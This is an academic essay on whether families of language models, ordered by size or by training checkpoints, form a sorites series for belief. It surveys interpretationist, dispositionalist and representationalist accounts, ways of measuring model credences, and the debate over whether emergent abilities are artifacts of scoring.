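# Families of Language Models as a Sorites Series for Belief

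## What is a sorites series, and what would one for belief look like?

The sorites paradox is an ancient Greek puzzle about words with unclear boundaries. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap either. Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived in the fourth century BC. The same puzzle arises with "bald", "tall", "child" and "blue".

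"Has beliefs" may be another such predicate, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, provide a long series of cases to test it on. Developers build these models in a range of sizes and train each one through many thousands of small adjustments. An untrained model clearly has no beliefs. Some philosophers think that large, fully trained models, or systems built around them, do have beliefs. If they are right, beliefs appear somewhere in the series, but it is hard to see how any one small step could produce them.

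### The argument and its conditions

Let F be a predicate and let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the cases in order. The argument then runs:

1. F does not apply to a₁.
2. For every i, if F does not apply to aᵢ, then F does not apply to aᵢ₊₁.
3. Therefore F does not apply to aₙ.

But aₙ is a pile of a million grains, and F obviously applies to it. Watson (2026) notes that the conventional argument reaches its conclusion either by mathematical induction, as here, or by a long chain of single steps. Oms and Zardini, in *An Introduction to the Sorites Paradox*, write out the chain for "bald", going from a man with 1 hair to a man with 100,000. It takes 99,999 applications of modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Because the argument uses so little logic, most proposed solutions reject the second premise, that no single step changes whether F applies, rather than the logic. In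 classical logic, though, if that premise is false, some step does change whether F applies, so there is a particular grain that turns a non-heap into a heap.

A sorites series is an ordering that runs from a clear non-case of a predicate to a clear case in steps that seem too small to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, last revised in 2025) gives three conditions for a genuine instance of the paradox. First, there must be a finite ordering of values on a dimension that determines whether the predicate applies, as height does for "tall" and age does for "old". Second, neighbours in the ordering must be indistinguishable or only slightly different. Third, the predicate must be true of the first value and false of the last. The third condition puts the positive case first, but the argument works equally well in reverse, and for belief it is more natural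 to start with the model that has none.

The number of grains is decisive for whether they make a heap only while their arrangement stays fixed. Oms and Zardini point out that a row of 100,000 grains along the floor is no heap, so they hold every dimension other than number constant from one case to the next. A sorites series for belief will also need to hold other dimensions constant.

The second premise is attractive because of tolerance, the principle that a sufficiently small difference never changes whether a predicate applies. Oms and Zardini distinguish tolerance from the weaker claim that no positive case is right next to a negative one. Tolerance adds that a verdict on one case carries over to its neighbour, which is how the argument moves along the series. The paradox gives a reason to doubt that vague predicates are tolerant, even though they seem to be.

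### Vagueness and ignorance

A vague predicate allows borderline cases and appears to lack a sharp boundary. A borderline case is one where the predicate neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man of 180 cm is a common example for "tall".

Not every case of doubt is a case of vagueness. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example that counting Mary's siblings is enough to settle whether she has 11, but whether she has *many* can remain unclear after the count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* similarly distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" for people who can only look at him, but his mother can reduce the doubt by weighing and measuring him. He is an absolute borderline case only if no method of inquiry could settle the matter. Charles Sanders Peirce was referring to absolute borderline cases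 in 1902 when he attributed vagueness to indeterminate habits of language, and explicitly not to anyone's ignorance.

A researcher who wonders whether a language model contradicts itself about geography has a relative doubt, because further investigation could settle it. She can ask the model ten thousand questions and, if she has access to it, inspect every number inside it. Suppose she has done all this, understands the results, and still cannot say whether the model has beliefs. If no further finding would help, she has an absolute borderline case. On views that tie belief to conscious experience, however, she may just not know whether the model has any experience, which would be ignorance of a fact about the model. Epistemicists, a minority among philosophers of vagueness, hold that even absolute borderline cases involve ignorance, because there is a sharp boundary that nobody can locate.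 The definition above allows for their view, since it requires only that the boundary *appear* to be missing.

Vagueness about whether someone believes something is different from vagueness in what they believe. A person can clearly believe that Mary has many siblings, although "many" is vague. Keefe (2026), in *Vague beliefs and reasoning*, is concerned with the first kind, the vagueness of belief itself as a category of mental state, and a series of models raises the same sort of question.

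### Language models, sizes and training

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a large language model, in the strict sense, as a function. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. The model itself does nothing more. A chatbot also needs a surrounding program that repeatedly draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model.

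The function consists of an architecture, which fixes what sort of calculation the model performs, and parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Size usually means the number of parameters. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, had the same architecture according to Peck's *Scale, abstraction, and connectionist models* (2021), but GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. "Scale" is a looser term that can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation.

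Training starts from random parameters and improves them by reducing an error, the training loss. For a language model the loss is the average, over all tokens in the training text, of

−log p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.50, the loss on that token is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At 0.51 it is about 0.67. The training program works out how much each parameter contributes to the error, then changes all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. In the simplest version one such update is

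θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ,

where θₜ stands for all the parameters after t updates, gₜ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for a small number that keeps the step short. Large training runs string together tens or hundreds of thousands of updates.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training, so a sequence of checkpoints records the model's development. A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce somewhat different models. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share a basic design and training procedure.

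*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested models with about 3 billion and about 7 billion parameters, including a pair from the Qwen family, on stories in which the model had to work out what a character believed from what that character could see. Three models at the smaller size failed or were unreliable, while three at the larger size solved the task. The word "belief" can mislead here, because the task tests whether a model can attribute beliefs to someone else, not whether it has beliefs of its own. The larger models are also more than twice the size of the smaller ones, so we shouldn't expect tolerance to hold between them.

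### The argument run on models

A sorites series in size requires imagining models that fill the gaps between existing ones. Let M₁ be a tiny model and Mₙ a very large one, with each model in between slightly larger than the last and all of them trained with the same recipe.

1. M₁ has no beliefs.
2. For every i, if Mᵢ has no beliefs, then Mᵢ₊₁, which has slightly more parameters, has none either.
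3. Therefore Mₙ has no beliefs.

The second version follows a single model through training. Let C₀ be the network with its random starting parameters, Cₜ the same network after t updates, and C_T the finished model.

1. C₀ has no beliefs.
2. For every t, if Cₜ has no beliefs, then Cₜ₊₁, one update later, has none either.
3. Therefore C_T has no beliefs.

Both arguments also work in reverse. If the finished model has beliefs, and undoing a single training update never removes them, then the network of random numbers it started as has beliefs too.

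The versions differ in what counts as a neighbour. Mᵢ and Mᵢ₊₁ are separate networks, each trained from scratch, so a difference between them might come mostly from their random starting points rather than the extra parameters. Cₜ and Cₜ₊₁ are the same network at successive moments in training, but developers save checkpoints only occasionally, and two saved checkpoints can be thousands of updates apart. Neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training is decisive by itself. A network with a hundred billion random parameters predicts text no better than a tiny one, so the number of parameters can matter only if the training recipe stays fixed, just as the number of grains matters only if their arrangement stays fixed. Whether real families and training runs come close enough to these idealised series is an empirical question.

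Philosophers also discuss an informal variant, the "forced march", in which a competent speaker must classify each case in turn. Suppose a philosopher has to say after every update whether the network has beliefs. She says "no" at C₀ and again at C₁. She must either keep that answer through to the finished model, whatever it can do, or change it between two networks whose behaviour she may be unable to tell apart.

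No published paper seems to apply this argument to a model family. The closest precedent is in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, where Keefe (2026) describes a sorites series that runs from a clear case of belief to a clear case of non-belief by gradually lowering the subject's confidence. Keefe's series varies the confidence of a single believer, whereas a series of models varies the candidate believer. "Is a believer" applies to anything that has beliefs at all, while "believes that p" applies to something that holds a particular proposition p, such as that Bern is in Switzerland. "Is confident that p" concerns the strength of that attitude, or credence, and a clear case of a believer can have a very low credence in p.

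Other writers on AI have come close to a sorites argument about belief. Shanahan arranges systems in a hierarchy, from the bare model through the chatbot to systems that can see, use tools or control a robot, and holds that the word "belief" gradually requires less caution at higher levels. This is a graded series, but each level adds a new capability, and a sorites argument needs steps that nobody would notice. Peck focuses on size and argues that higher levels of abstraction are likely to emerge once a network passes some threshold of quantity and complexity, but does not use this claim to set up a paradox about belief. In a TIME article, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that the properties that make something a mind, in one undemanding sense of the word, emerge gradually and without a sharp boundary.

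### The two ends of the series

A sorites series needs a clear case at each end. For belief, that means assuming the first model has no beliefs and the last one has some.

The first half is fairly safe, and safer for training than for size. C₀ produces tokens more or less at random, so no plausible theory of belief would attribute beliefs to it. M₁ is tiny, but it has been trained and predicts text a little better than chance, which could matter on very permissive theories. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that on some accounts a simple learning program would have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that served its goals. They also mention the worry that certain views would attribute beliefs to a thermometer. Even so, a defender of the size version can always pick a smaller M₁.

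Whether language models have beliefs is in dispute. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that no theory of belief is generally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents remains controversial. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) denied that a simple question-answering system built on a language model has beliefs, properly speaking. He later explained in a note that his point was about the appropriate use of the word "belief". He thinks the word originally belongs to situations like checking whether a pot is full of water and reporting back, which such a system cannot do. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues, by contrast, that the ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs to these models gives a defeasible reason to accept that they have them.

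Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further, but their claim is about what they call language agents, which are programs that add a written memory, goals and a planning routine to a language model. The best candidate for an agent's belief is then a sentence in its memory that guides what it does, and almost all the theories they survey count such agents as believers. Someone who accepts this but still doubts whether bare models have beliefs can build the series out of agents instead, keeping the surrounding program fixed and changing only the model from one agent to the next.

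The series might also end in the borderline region. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* treats "believe" as a vague predicate with in-between cases, where a careful speaker should neither simply ascribe the belief nor simply deny it. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that belief depends on actual and potential behaviour together with conscious experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read this view as implying that a system with the right behaviour and the right internal transitions but no experience would be a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness. The largest model might then be a clear case of belief* but only a borderline case of belief, so the same models would form a complete sorites series for "belief*" but only half of one for "belief".

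The puzzle survives even if the last model's status is uncertain. Oms and Zardini mention a version of the baldness argument that stops at 50,000 hairs, where it is unclear whether the man is bald. The conclusion is no longer obviously false, but it would be odd to think the argument had *established* it. A sceptic about machine belief is in a similar position. The size version would show that no model built to the recipe has beliefs, however large it is and whatever it can do, without anyone having examined a model past the first. A parallel argument that starts from a fertilised egg and proceeds day by day would show that no adult human has beliefs.

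## Which capacities count towards having beliefs?

Researchers need to know which measurable properties of a language model bear on belief before they can say where along a series beliefs might begin. Philosophers disagree about this because they disagree about what a belief is. Three accounts matter most here, and each leads to a different measurement.

### Three accounts of belief

Suppose Anna believes that Bern is in Switzerland. Interpretationists, among them Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think she has this belief because it makes sense of what she does. If she wants a weekend in Switzerland and buys a ticket to Bern, an observer who credits her with the belief and the desire can predict the purchase. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman give a precise version of this view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational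 predicts its actions "sufficiently well". For a series of language models, an interpretationist would measure how well such hypotheses predict each model's choices.

Dispositionalists hold that a belief consists in a pattern of tendencies. For them, Anna's belief that Bern is in Switzerland consists in tendencies such as answering "Switzerland" when asked where Bern is, concluding that a friend in Bern is in Switzerland, and feeling surprised by a map that puts the city in Austria. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to tend to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever brain mechanism causes those tendencies. A dispositionalist would therefore measure how reliably each model shows the relevant pattern across many situations.

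Representationalists hold that a model believes Bern is in Switzerland only if it has an internal state that represents this and plays the right part in reasoning and action. They would look inside each model for such a state, and they can deny beliefs to something that behaves exactly as a believer would. Schwitzgebel imagines an object of solid balsa wood that would always act exactly like someone with a certain belief. Such an object is presumably physically impossible, but on a purely behavioural view it would have the belief. A representationalist would disagree, because nothing inside the wood represents anything.

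In people, these capacities mostly occur together, but in a series of models they may not. A model might answer questions about Bern consistently while its internal states remain disorganized, or carry the information internally and still contradict itself. The borderline cases could then fall at different points in the same series, depending on the account of belief.

### Predicting a model's choices

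Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the interpretationist definition. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The social cases came from Werewolf, a party game in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The scientific cases described a survey experiment, and the model predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

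For every case the researchers asked 16 separate questions. Three concerned the probability of the unknown fact: the model gave a number, picked a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and chose among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was plain, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 spelled out the stakes in three mathematically equivalent ways. A prompt might instruct the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. It might instead say that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient, or offer a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. In all three versions, someone who maximises expected value acts when

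4p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 0.2.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's credence in the unknown fact. Stated probabilities should scatter around z, and for each yes-or-no decision the chance of acting should follow

logit Pr(act | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). The value of β shows how sharply the decision depends on the credence. Take a decision on which a model acts half the time when z is 0.2, and suppose z rises to 0.3. With β = 1 the model now acts about 63% of the time, and with β = 10 more than 99% of the time. The simple formula is important, because a flexible enough one could squeeze any behaviour whatever into a single number.

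After fitting the formula to one set of cases, the researchers tested it on new ones. They inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions alone and predicted the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of comparisons in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance. Less capable models scored much lower, broadly in line with a general index of capability. In the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

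The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. Many acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the choice as a bet, although the stakes were the same. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that beliefs usefully describe highly capable models and did not necessarily describe early ones. They add that even the less capable models' answers vary systematically with z, though weakly and noisily, so their results look more like a gradual improvement in fit than a switch from no beliefs to some. The nine models are not a sorites series, because they come from several developers and differ in training recipe as well as size. The three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, come closest to a model family, but each is at least twice the size of the one before.

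### Dispositions and in-between believing

Prediction of choices is only part of what interests a dispositionalist. Schwitzgebel's account also covers inferences and conscious experiences, but his test for language models concerns only belief*, which does not require consciousness. A model has the belief* that P if

- it consistently gives P as its answer to a direct question;
- it often brings in P where P bears on something else it is writing;
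- it rarely denies P, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws conclusions from P together with its other beliefs*, when those conclusions matter to what it is writing;
- all this stays fairly stable until evidence against P comes along.

Schwitzgebel gives no numbers for "consistently", "often" or "rarely", and regards the imprecision as an advantage. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt, which is correct. He would not ascribe a belief* about the matter to a model whose answers change like this. But he found that models of that time gave very stable answers about the capital of France, and thought this was probably enough for a belief* that it is Paris.

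The test applies to one proposition at a time, and a model with a single belief* counts as having beliefs*. The first clear case in the series could therefore appear early in training, on a fact that the training text repeats very often, while the model still does poorly on chemistry.

Schwitzgebel argues in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that it is sometimes not quite accurate to describe a person either as believing something or as failing to believe it. One of his examples is a man who slowly forgets the name of a neighbour from across the hall. The man knows the name at first, later recalls it in some situations and not in others, and by eighty has no memory of the neighbour at all. Schwitzgebel finds it odd to suppose that the belief vanishes at one particular moment. His example is in effect a sorites series for a single human belief, with days as its steps.

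An in-between belief differs from a middling credence. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads has a clear attitude, whereas the forgetful man might be certain of the name on Monday and draw a blank on Tuesday. Schwitzgebel thinks that neither degrees of confidence nor stored representations capture such cases well, and that dispositions do better because a person can have some of the relevant ones and lack others. A defender of credences could reply that the man's confidence varies with the situation, but she would still have to say which situation settles what he believes. Schwitzgebel's later article *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* extends the idea to belief in general, which he treats as fuzzy and continuous, with central and peripheral cases.

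A checkpoint that answers a direct question correctly but ignores the answer in its reasoning would also be a peripheral case. A test that covers only part of the pattern can miss this. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) based their test on Schwitzgebel's condition about direct questions and added a check for simple implications, such as inferring "blackbirds have wings" from "birds have wings" and "a blackbird is a bird". They found only a loose connection between coherence and model size. However, a model could pass their test and still abandon its answer as soon as a user objected.

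### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, have practical reasons for looking inside the model. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model has no obvious use for money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and helps determine the model's output. A common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

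A model's internal state has to meet four standards to count as belief-like, three of which are accuracy, coherence and uniformity. *Accuracy* requires the state to match the facts reasonably well on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. *Coherence* requires it to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change how it is marked. *Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the state to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.

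The remaining standard, *use*, concerns what the model does with the state. To test it, researchers can, for example, push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, that is some evidence that it was relying on the state.

A state can meet one standard and fail another. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, tested a probe that other scientists had built to separate true statements from false ones. The probe was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It had picked up something that correlated with truth on the original list but did not behave like truth under negation. Conversely,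 a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could be perfectly coherent, but it would be inaccurate wherever most Westerners are wrong.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree and set no minimum. The better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. Even people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein also decline to say how a model's beliefs should change while training alters its parameters, so their standards apply to each checkpoint separately.

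Another representational view adds the condition that an internal state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that it is a mistake to falsely believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to falsely imagine it. In a model that has only learned to predict text, an internal state serves its purpose if it improves the predictions, whether or not it is true. On this argument, such a model may represent the world without having beliefs. Fine-tuning, a later phase of training, can change this if human raters reward truthful answers.

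The argument would put every checkpoint from the first phase of training on the same side of the line, however capable the model had become. Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related inference, from the goal of training to the way a model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth as a by-product. But Hofweber and colleagues can grant that a model tracks the truth as a means to better predictions, because their condition is about what makes a state correct. The start of fine-tuning is not an exact boundary either. They hold that internal states can acquire truth as a goal during this phase, but one small update that rewards one truthful answer seems unlikely to be enough.

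### Do the methods measure credences at all?

All this assumes that the measurements measure belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt this for credences. They argue that when scientists write that a model is 75% confident of something, they generally mean it literally. The scientists ascribe confidence in claims about the world, so they can't just be talking about which word comes next. Many also want models to be honest about their own confidence, which presupposes that models have some, so they aren't only after useful forecasts. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have credences, they see a "distinct possibility" that the usual attributions are generally false, because the three usual methods may all fail to track the truth.

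The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. The reply is partly random, so the same model may give 75% one time and 90% the next.

A researcher can also repeat a factual question 100 times and count the answers. If "David Fincher" comes up 95 times in reply to "Who directed *Fight Club*?", she infers a credence of about 95%. But the count depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The model gives each possible token k a score xₖ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by

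pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T),

where T is the temperature. With two possible answers whose scores differ by 1, the favourite has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2, although nothing in the model has changed. Keeling and Street accept that a researcher could avoid the distortion by using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens. They still see no explanation of why the resulting frequencies should reflect credences.

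The remaining method reads the probabilities directly, for instance the probability of "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?". These probabilities belong to tokens, and a credence is in a proposition. Since "sure" and "absolutely" also express agreement, a researcher might add up all the affirmative tokens and set aside irrelevant ones like "triangle":

credence in X = P(affirmative) / [P(affirmative) + P(negative)].

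This leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which express attitudes of their own, and it is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the result.

The worry about randomness is the easiest to answer. Noisy measurements can still be informative, and Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy measurement of z. They sampled every response at temperature 1, and in their best models a single stated probability was still a good guide to the other answers. This doesn't show that z is a credence in Keeling and Street's sense, a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. An interpretationist will say that z only needs to predict the choices well enough. Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

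Hofweber and colleagues propose a general link between token probabilities and credences, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Any such link needs a rule for handling the word "probably" and reworded questions. A dispositionalist, however, can say that if a model agrees that Fincher directed the film under one wording but hesitates under another, the measurement may be accurate and the model may be an in-between believer.

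Keeling and Street object that a probe could predict truth from a state that was really a desire, if the strength of the desire happened to correlate with the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use addresses this, since altering a belief and altering a desire should affect a model's output differently, though they concede that nobody yet has comprehensive tests for use.

The sceptical case matters particularly when comparing models along a series. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities summarise a weak model's behaviour less well than a strong model's. If a researcher plots stated confidence against model size, part of any trend may arise because stated confidence becomes a better measure as the models improve.

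### Matching the accounts to measurements

Three kinds of evidence are available for model families and training runs: how consistent the models' answers are, what probes detect in their activations, and how the answers change in response to new information. These bear on accounts of belief in different ways.

| Account | Consistency | Probed representations | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Makes choices predictable from one set of beliefs | Not required | A rational believer's choices should follow the evidence |
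| Dispositionalism | Part of what believing is | Not required | Part of what believing is: answers stay stable until there is counter-evidence |
| Representationalism | Required of the internal state | The main evidence, together with tests of use | Herrmann and Levinstein leave it open |

None of the accounts gives a numerical threshold for belief. Goldstein and Lederman's definition requires predictions that succeed "sufficiently well". Schwitzgebel expects no rigid criterion to work and recommends ascribing a belief* when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. A researcher could stipulate that a model has beliefs once z explains 70% of the variance in its choices. That would be a precisification, an admissible way of making a vague predicate precise. But nothing in interpretationism favours 70% over 69%, and it would be strange to think that a model at 69% lacked something that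 a model at 70% had. The same applies to a threshold of 95 consistent answers out of 100, or of 80% accuracy for a probe.

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards raise a further difficulty because they produce four scores but no rule for trading one off against another. If one checkpoint has a more accurate representation and the next a more coherent one, the standards do not settle which is closer to having beliefs, let alone whether either has them.

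## Why can the same ability look gradual on one measure and sudden on another?

A researcher who has chosen one capacity to measure, such as giving consistent answers, still has to turn a model's answers into a score. She can give credit for each correct part or only for a perfect answer, and she can look at questions one by one or average over thousands of them. Depending on these choices, the same answers from the same models can show either gradual improvement or a sudden jump. Most of what scientists know about this comes from a dispute that began in 2022 over arithmetic and exam questions.

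### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph against scale, performance stays near random guessing up to a certain point and then rises well above it. Extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. Scale here mostly means the amount of training computation, which in the families they studied grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

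One of their curves shows results on an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a public collection of over 200 tests for language models. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, before performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a Google family of models, the jump came at 68 billion.

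The size at which an ability appears depends on the training recipe, and Wei and colleagues did not treat it as a fixed property of the ability. A version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tests where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Within one family, though, a real jump would be a reason to reject the sorites premise that no single step makes a difference, at least if the jump remained when the steps were small.

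Wei and colleagues already recognized that the scoring might be partly responsible for the sudden jumps. If a long answer counts only when it is perfect, a model can improve without raising its score until the whole answer is right. On six BIG-Bench tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers was falling even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because they also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to write a long answer.

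### How a score can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a general objection. They start from the well-supported observation that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose that for a model with N parameters the loss per token is

loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that the loss shrinks as N increases. Because the loss on a token is −log p, with p the probability of the correct token,

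p = exp(−loss(N)),

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has k tokens, that the model gets each of them right with probability p, and that these successes are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is then

accuracy ≈ pᵏ = exp(−k · (N/c)^α).

The table gives the result for an answer of ten tokens, together with the average number of wrong tokens, which is 10(1 − p).

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all ten are right (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
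|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.60 to 0.70 removes one wrong token and raises the rate of perfect answers by about 2 percentage points, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes slightly less than one wrong token but raises that rate by about 56 points. Someone who sees only the middle column would think that very little changes at first and a lot changes later.

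Most families have only a few models, which makes the effect stronger. Suppose a family has four models, each ten times the size of the one before, and each step cuts the loss per token to a third, from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.033. The rates of perfect ten-token answers are then about 0.01%, 5%, 37% and 72%. Small tests also make the ability seem to start suddenly. At p = 0.60, a model gives a perfect answer about six times in a thousand, so a test with 100 questions will probably produce no perfect answers, and the model will appear unable to do the task.

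Real figures show the same pattern. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites scores on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Suppose for simplicity that every answer has three digits and that a model gets each digit right independently. The chance of getting each digit right is then the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Scored by whole answers, improvement speeds up, from about 6 points per doubling of size between the first two models to about 19 between the last two, while scored by single digits it slows down, from about 19 points per doubling to about 13.

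The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a mistake in carrying a digit can make the digits that depend on it wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues use the formula as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the answer may be a single token. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from 0 to 1 on that question. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps, although no probability has changed by much. This explanation is a reply to Wei and colleagues' point about tests without long answers.

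The chance of a perfect answer rises steeply but continuously with p, the probability of getting each token right. If p rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the chance of getting ten tokens right rises only from about 10.7% to 12.2%, so neighbouring models in the series still have similar scores. The multiple-choice score on a single question, by contrast, is discontinuous, and an arbitrarily small change in probability can flip it. But nobody would conclude that a model had acquired a new capacity because one of its probabilities rose slightly above one half.

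### Making jumps disappear and appear

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly. A larger test showed that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance. As the formula predicts, the rate of perfect answers fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer.

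They couldn't run the other families with claimed emergent abilities, so they looked at published BIG-Bench results. Of the 39 measures in common use there, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. In a list other researchers compiled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under either the multiple-choice score or exact match with the correct text. LaMDA's emergent abilities on several multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, a continuous measure of its probabilities.

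In the most persuasive experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a "reconstruction ability" as the share of test images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, this ability appeared suddenly at a particular size. They got a similar result with networks that classified handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters increased gradually, but a jump appeared when networks got credit only for classifying every character in a short sequence correctly.

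These experiments show that a scoring method can produce a jump by itself, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may have real emergent abilities.

Berti and colleagues criticize the smooth measures too. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Token edit distance may therefore measure resemblance to the right answer more than skill at addition. They also object to a graph whose logarithmic vertical axis makes an increase in accuracy from below 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

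Some of their counterevidence is weaker. They cite a jump in French-to-English translation scores under BLEU as evidence that jumps still appear on continuous measures. BLEU compares short sequences of words in a translation with those in a reference text. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU itself can change sharply. It multiplies the scores for sequences of different lengths, so a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence.

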